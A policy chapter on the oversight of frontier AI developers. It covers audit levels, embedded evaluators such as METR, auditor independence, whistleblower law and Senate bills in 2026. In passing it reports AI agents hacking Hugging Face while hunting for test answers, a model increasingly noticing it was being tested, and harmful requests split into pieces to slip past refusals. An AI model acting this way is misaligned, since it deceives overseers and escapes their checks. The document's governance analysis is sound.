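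Like nuclear operators, frontier developers are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, but in most other ways they are closer to the chemical companies. Nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could tell each other about their problems without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and their problems are often trade secrets. Competition law may also make them wary of agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

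AI companies don't seem to fear being ruined by one another's accidents either. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its share sale four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and after disclosing break-ins by its own models. In the payoff example, fear alone would make both companies pause if a disaster cost each of them more than $300 billion. Executives who expect a bad incident to bring some hearings and a lawsuit expect to lose far less than that.

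A legislature could create some of this shared fate. Under American law, if a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, and the maximum contribution is more than $100 million per reactor. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety, although it would compensate only victims who could bring a claim. The companies would also need a regulator like the one that shut down Peach Bottom, and the United States has no such regulator for frontier AI.

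## Outside evaluators and auditors

The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. Few people have audited a frontier developer, so it is unclear what those auditors will do. An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests its systems or examines its safety practices. Most evaluators so far have tested single models. An audit goes further by having an independent party use non-public information to check the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard.

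### From testing a model to auditing a company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that an evaluator can be right about a model and still mislead people about the company that built it. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The evaluator examines the best-behaved system. A developer also runs research models, previews and internal tools, some of them with wider permissions than the product it sells.
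- The developer changes the system after the test, for example by connecting the same model to a new tool or loosening a filter.
- Safe parts combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may carry it out in harmless-looking pieces spread over several.
- The product is secure but the company is not. Thieves who copy a model's weights from a poorly guarded server can run it without any of the safeguards that the evaluator tested.

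An auditor who examined only OpenAI's products would have missed the unreleased model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

An audit of the whole company would therefore cover its computing hardware and its management as well as its models. The hardware matters because a company might run large, unannounced training jobs. Management matters because auditors can better judge how far to trust a document if they know who wrote it and under what pressure.

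At the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and they assessed a system only once, though the developer kept changing it. Their contracts were confidential, and developers sometimes did not name the evaluators they had used. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

Even a full audit of this kind would miss some of what matters to future generations. The proposal covers deliberate misuse, AI systems that behave in unintended ways, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It leaves out changes to society as a whole, such as people gradually losing skills they no longer practise. Brundage and colleagues designed the framework for harms that an auditor can trace to one company's actions, though they do not object to auditing for these wider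 changes. Lock-in that developed over several decades, with many companies and governments contributing, would be hard to trace to one company.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels according to how much confidence they justify.

| Level | What the auditor does | What she can catch | What she can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Spends a few weeks or months on one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Other systems; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
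| 2, moderate | Spends months on one or more systems, interviews staff, reads internal records and repeats some of the company's tests | Carelessness; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas she did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Stays for years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
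| 4, very high | Works continuously alongside other independent teams, with surprise inspections and records that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including quite small secret runs | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company that lies. A level 1 auditor, for example, might report that in three weeks of testing she found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 she could add that she had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. She would need level 3 to say that the company had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. American and Chinese officials checking each other's compliance with a treaty might need level 4, because each side would assume that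 the other could cheat.

The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 1 already exists. In October 2025, for instance, METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote about its own models. METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, as well as public evidence.

Level 3 looked very difficult in January 2026, and level 4 was not feasible. At these levels the auditor has to show that nothing is missing, which is much harder than checking what the company shows her. One way is to account for all of the company's computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and its records account for 95% of their use over a month. The other 5% could be idle time and faulty logs, or 5,000 chips used full-time on a secret model. To rule out the secret model, the auditor needs records that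 the company cannot falsify, and nobody yet knows how to produce them reliably at that scale.

Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Developers are limited less by money than by the supply of skilled people. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $5 million in about two hours. The specialised non-profits and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people on this work between them, and level 4 requires several teams that are independent of one another.

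Some of the paper's 48 authors worked for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, non-profit evaluators that would gain influence if audits became normal. But the paper criticises such organisations' current reliance on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

### Evaluators inside the company

Much of the evidence needed for a deeper audit is held only by the developer. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work at the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues argue that this makes unexpected findings easier to investigate, because an evaluator who finds a strange record can ask the engineer who produced it. It can also be more secure than remote work, because the evaluator can use a company laptop in the developer's office, so the developer does not have to expose sensitive systems over the internet.

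Evaluators working inside a developer can also watch a model during training. While OpenAI was training its o3 model in 2025, the rate at which the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop mentioning such thoughts, so someone who examines only the finished version could miss them. The developer's own tests can miss problems too. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

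Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that a developer and its evaluators have to make.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | How the company monitors its AI agents; what limits it places on them; whether its models have the goals it intended | All three as a minimum |
| How to gather information | Direct access to systems; talking to staff; reading documents | All three |
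| How long to stay | A fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
| When to visit, if not there continuously | At the developer's invitation; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | On a schedule, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
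| What to publish | Nothing; the fact that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Whom to warn | Nobody in particular; a senior safety manager; a board or trust; a government | The safety manager, then the board or trust, with governments added as the practice matures |

Each choice about when evaluators visit and how long they stay involves a tradeoff between the developer's convenience and the value of the result. A company that chooses when to invite evaluators may invite them only when it expects good news. A visit of fixed length is easy to plan but may end just as the evaluator finds something interesting. An evaluator who stays permanently may grow too friendly with the staff, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review her findings.

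Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the developer block the report and disclose only that a review took place. This could persuade more companies to take part. Readers would probably suspect bad news whenever a company used the clause, which might discourage its use, but they still would not know what the evaluator had found.

Companies also worry about creating evidence against themselves. After a data breach at Capital One, an American court ordered the bank to hand over a report that its security consultant had written. If embedded assessments are voluntary, only the developers that agree to them take on this risk, which is a good argument for making the assessments compulsory.

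### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, some of the weaknesses METR found would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. This supports the case for having evaluators work on site. METR (2026) concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR described the exercise.

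Anthropic received the full 26-page report, but only some METR staff could read even a redacted version. METR's managers could therefore do only limited checks on the work of the one colleague who took part.

The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had tighter limits. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research first had only two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not question the model that carried out the attack or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to ask OpenAI to explain how it had assembled the records it gave them. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of its scope and terms.

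They still added to OpenAI's account of why the attack happened. OpenAI had described a search for the answers to the test, and one of the main motives they identified was the AI agents' desire to understand how the software that scored the test worked.

The investigators also had far more records than they could read. Three people who each read one record every five minutes would finish about 1,700 in six eight-hour days. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also admitted that the field lacks good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

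Investigators can partly correct for this by re-reading a random sample of the records. But even if they find no problems in 300 records that an AI agent had passed as harmless, the agent could still have missed problems in almost 1% of the rest, or nearly 1,000 records out of 100,000. If the same developer made both the agent and the model under investigation, the two might also share blind spots.

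### What the companies promised and what they granted

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The terms were harder to agree on. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

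Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access to its models on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and could publish their assessments without prior approval. Anthropic also encouraged its own staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

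METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic can therefore still suppress an unfavourable outside report on one of the most dangerous subjects.

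OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. They have different tasks, which the newsletter thezvi sets out:

- Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this. It has a team of six.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a further agreement.
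- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both sides intend a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table compares what the two chief executives promised with what their companies granted.

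| | Promised in September | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Employee-like access (Altman) | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Substantive talks only with staff on an approved list, unless OpenAI's managers are involved; no access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
| Documents and systems | Permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams (Amodei) | Roughly what the risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records, depending on the task |
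| Duration | Ongoing (Amodei) | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | Developer cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable (Amodei) | No veto | Apollo will publish two reports, but Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Security-sensitive, privileged, commercially sensitive or third parties' confidential material (Amodei) | Narrow categories; METR can object in public | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions; it can explain how this affects them |

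Apollo also cannot publish important information that an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of working on site, hearing things that nobody has written down.

According to the newsletter, none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in and complained that OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks.

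OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the industry had no established standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors could ask to speak to staff who were not on the list, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays NPR's report. Anthropic had agreed to broader terms a month earlier despite the lack of standards. Its terms are also recent, and how it behaves when METR wants to publish something damaging will matter more than the wording.

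### Whom the evaluators depend on

An evaluator can depend on a developer for money, access or friendship. Financial dependence is the easiest to regulate. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit and their pay not to depend on the result. Under Anthropic's similar conditions, its evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

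Other professions also limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An auditor who worked only for six developers and earned the same from each would get about 17% of her income from each one.

AI developers can have close commercial ties to their assessors. Before signing up Goodfire as an assessor, OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down. A company that OpenAI has tried to buy may still do excellent research, but outsiders would be unwise to treat it as an auditor.

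METR depends less on developers' money because it does not accept payment from them for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits from them. Its social ties are closer. SE Gyges wrote an essay titled *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR began as part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, for which Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and later joined Anthropic himself.

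These ties do not show that METR has softened a finding. The field is small, and almost anyone who can evaluate a frontier model has worked, studied or shared funders with someone who builds one. The greater danger may be that people who agree about which risks matter will overlook the same things.

METR's published reviews are better evidence of how independent it is. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the part of an Anthropic risk report on the use of AI in AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey of how people used the models, which METR thought was weak evidence of the overall level of risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator, so METR did not lose its place over that criticism. But a weak argument in a report is easy to fix, and METR has not yet had to publish a finding that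 would delay a model worth billions of dollars.

METR has also tried to make redactions less of a threat to its independence. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged the redactions by four criteria, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information but had no right to approve the text. The report states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check this themselves, but assurance from an outsider who has seen the full version is useful.

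The main weakness is still that evaluators depend on developers for access. No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR in its offices, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners. A developer that ended such an arrangement could cite security or cost. METR would then lose the material for much of its research, so it can be honest only if it is prepared to lose that access.

Relying on one evaluator also means that if it misunderstands some kind of danger, it may miss that danger at several companies at once. METR, for example, works inside Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company also planned to have METR review Anthropic's security incidents. METR itself has warned people not to assume that it officially oversees the leading companies and would raise the alarm if something were wrong.

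### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. After a 1996 court ruling, the state required many polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors. The auditors visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Over two years they studied 473 factories, randomly assigning 233 to the new system and keeping the other 240 on the old one. Because the assignment was random, any large difference that later appeared between the groups was probably due to the new system.

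The new system made four changes:

- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians returned to some factories to repeat a random sample of the readings, about one in five.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' results.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers to satisfy everyone.

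Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories that had not chosen them. So the new system did not work just by attracting more honest auditors.

The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

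The experiment tested several changes together, so we cannot tell exactly how much each one contributed. Repeat measurements may have been essential, since an auditor who no longer needs to please the factory could still save effort by inventing a number. Repeat measurements resemble the planted violations in Rahman's contract, because an auditor never knows which of her readings someone will check.

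A legislature could copy much of this for frontier AI. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, and a public body would choose the auditor and set her fee. Repeat checks would be harder, because a second technician can measure the same chimney a few days later, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model has the goals its makers intended. A second auditor could repeat the first one's tests and read the same records, which would catch laziness and made-up results, but she would be less likely to catch a mistake that the whole field was making.

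A regulator also has to act on auditors' reports. Factories in Gujarat cut pollution because a truthful report could lead to a penalty. In the United States, no regulator yet has clear legal authority to stop a frontier developer based on an auditor's findings.

### Credit ratings and the auditors of auditors

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when companies pay for their own evaluations. These agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors paid for ratings until about 1970, when Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie later compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

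In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities. The ratings failed partly because the agencies' statistical models greatly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. The way the agencies were paid also contributed, because banks could take their business to whichever agency gave the most generous ratings, which left the agencies little reason to look for faults in their models.

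In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind, much as the regulator assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law required a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system. Rating agencies still rely mainly on fees from issuers.

Accounting has gone further. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, writes their standards and inspects their work. Listed companies pay most of its costs through a compulsory fee, so audit firms cannot cut its budget by taking their business elsewhere.

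The board thought the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024 and 46% of those it inspected in 2023. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Still, these auditors had detailed standards, decades of practice and the prospect of inspection, and AI auditors without any of these are likely to do worse.

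Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. The accounting board's history shows why such a body needs oversight too. Some of its staff leaked confidential lists of planned inspections to former colleagues who had taken jobs at KPMG, one of the largest firms. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges that it had used the lists to improve its audit files before the inspections and that its staff had cheated in training exams. KPMG eventually reported the leak itself, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, pursued the case.

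Insurers could also pay the auditors, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. An insurer loses money if an auditor misses a danger that later leads to a claim, so it has a reason to want accurate audits. But it cares only about claims that someone can bring while the policy applies, so its auditors have little reason to look for harm that will appear in 2100.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

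Illinois's frontier AI bill, SB 315, in the text that Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance". Because the audits are compulsory, developers can't gain an advantage by refusing scrutiny. But the developer still hires the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system, and a company that promises little in its framework can easily comply, as it can under California's SB 53.

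The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators if they can find them. Signing is voluntary, and as of January 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

A California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, as introduced in 2025. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence if someone sued it over harm the model caused. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. American financial regulations once created a similar demand for high credit ratings, because many of them allowed institutions to hold only highly rated bonds. The bill would also have made it harder for an injured person to win compensation if the certifier had made a mistake.

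AB 1405, as the California Assembly passed it in 2025, would have required anyone auditing AI systems to enrol with a state agency. The agency would have published details about the auditors and accepted reports of misconduct. This would have let the public see who was doing this work and whether anyone had complained about them, though enrolment would not have proved that an auditor was competent.

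A public register would also make it possible to copy Gujarat's auditing system. Illinois could keep its yearly audit but have a state agency pick the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, pay it from a fee on developers, and have a second firm repeat part of the audit. The list would have to be long enough for random selection to make a difference. In 2026 only a few organisations could have audited a frontier developer, and several of them already worked for the companies they would have to audit.

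## Employees, legislatures and courts

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why the US Congress seemed to spend so little time checking on government agencies. Their article *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* described two kinds of oversight. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work themselves and look for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they create rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress's apparent neglect of oversight was a preference for the fire-alarm kind.

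Suppose an industry makes 10,000 decisions a year and 50 of them break the rules. A committee that inspects 200 decisions at random will find one violation on average. If the people harmed by 30 of the violations complain, the committee learns of 30 without inspecting anything. The complainants do most of the work of finding the violations, and legislators earn the gratitude of the voters they help.

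If a decision made this year will first hurt people in 2100, nobody will complain this year, and a legislature that relies on complaints will conclude that nothing is wrong. Poorly organised living people have a similar problem, but they can organise. Future people need somebody alive today to complain on their behalf, and a developer's own employees usually get the first chance to do so.

### What employees can see and whom they can tell

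Outside evaluators see what a developer agrees to show them, but an employee may also see an alert that nobody followed up, an earlier draft of a risk report, or a model that the company will never release. OpenAI's staff saw the AI agents' improvised message board in May 2026, about two months before anyone outside the company knew of it. Employees are also hard to replace as a source because OpenAI now limits which of its staff some evaluators can question.

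The law protects some of them if they speak up.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed US law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Violations of the EU AI Act | Violations of federal law, security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
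| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the issue | The company or a public authority, and the public in some circumstances | Federal officials, Congress, or people inside the company |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 |

Under SB 53, if a dismissed employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors at least every three months, unless a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing. This could make boards more likely to hear warnings before a disaster.

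But the law leaves out contractors and most engineers, and the danger reported must meet its high threshold for a catastrophic risk. Someone who saw the message board in May would have struggled to show that it met this threshold. She would have had a better case if she could show that the company had broken its own published safety framework. The EU's protections are broader, and the AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025, but those protections would probably be of little help to an employee whom OpenAI dismissed in San Francisco.

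None of these laws makes speaking up profitable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases, which resembles Becker and Stigler's idea of giving enforcers a share. If California paid 30% of SB 53's maximum fine, the informant would receive $300,000. That is less than 1% of what the average Anthropic employee's stock was worth when the company went public.

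### Speaking out together

Employees take less risk when many of them speak out together, as a group did in July 2026 with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A company would find it hard to accuse the signatories of revealing secrets, because a letter about the pace of development needs no leaked evidence. The letter also addresses a danger that no whistleblower law covers, since a whole industry can move too fast without any company breaking a rule.

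By mid-September some of the industry's leaders were themselves calling for a slower pace, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It is hard to say how much the letter contributed. Reuters connected the growing alarm to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said he had left partly because AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Resigning is a greater sacrifice than signing a letter, so it may be more persuasive. OpenAI's staff showed their collective power in 2023, when their threat to leave forced the board to take Altman back, but they have not used that threat to stop a model.

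### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers, whom the press identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say publicly what the information was.

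The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said the company told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, though talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

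Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. All three researchers had spoken publicly about AI risk for weeks and kept their jobs. On 10 September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI had wanted to punish public criticism, it could have done so earlier. But an employee who helps outsiders find evidence threatens a company more than one who states opinions in public, so OpenAI's tolerance of the posts does not rule out the researchers' explanation.

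Without the details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to repeat those secrets in public. But it could also easily use an accusation that nobody can check to remove a critic. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that OpenAI had dismissed two other safety researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. It also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company later.

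SB 53 might protect the warnings that Korbak says he gave inside the company, if he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger. It probably would not protect what any of the three told METR, because it covers only disclosures to public authorities and people within the company. A legislature could close this gap by adding accredited evaluators to the list of people an employee may safely tell.

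Wang thought the dismissals signalled to the remaining employees that they "could be next, without being told why". If she is right, the main damage is invisible, because employees who decide to keep quiet leave no record. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The company signed a new agreement with METR in November, but on narrower terms than Altman had led people to expect.

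### Bills that one senator could stop

A warning is useful only if someone responds to it. The US Senate considered several responses in September 2026, and two failed because of a single objection.

On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring advanced AI systems to have a developer-controlled "kill switch". Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that such a broad rule could affect search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

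On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. He had introduced it with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). He sought unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block by objecting. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Senators never voted on the bill, so its failure does not show how many supported it.

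Cruz was negotiating a different bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the version Reuters described, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. The bill would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. On the day of Cruz's objection, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that these talks had stalled.

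Schatz told Grube (2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*) that he wanted Congress to act before something "horrifying" happened. But Congress prefers to respond to complaints rather than look for problems itself. Warner promised to keep pushing his bill, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and he would then have to reintroduce it.

The elections of 3 November improved its chances. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. A veto is quite possible, since Trump said in September that existing laws were adequate.

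Cruz has since said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in early December Congress still had no consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a House bill to override only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

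In one exit poll in November, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. People notice a data centre when it comes to their town or raises their electricity bill, so legislators who respond to these concerns may pass good laws on electricity but do little about lock-in.

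### What hearings can reveal

Hearings in 2026 produced several useful admissions, mostly about governments. California's August hearing exposed the gap in the state's reporting law, and Kessler's testimony in the House showed how little review preceded the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models. In November the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues.

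Legislators control officials' budgets and powers, which gives them strong leverage. A company's chief executive can more easily answer in generalities. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified in early December about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, his answers did little to reassure lawmakers, the Associated Press reported. Journalists had uncovered the story weeks earlier, so the hearings followed the usual "fire-alarm" pattern, in which legislators act after others raise a concern.

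Admissions also change nothing by themselves. California legislators learned of the gap in their reporting law within a month of the attack, but they have to amend the law to close it. The Commerce Department, however, closed a loophole in November that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and it blacklisted seven Asian companies. It acted amid newspaper investigations and pressure from Congress, so the committees can claim only part of the credit.

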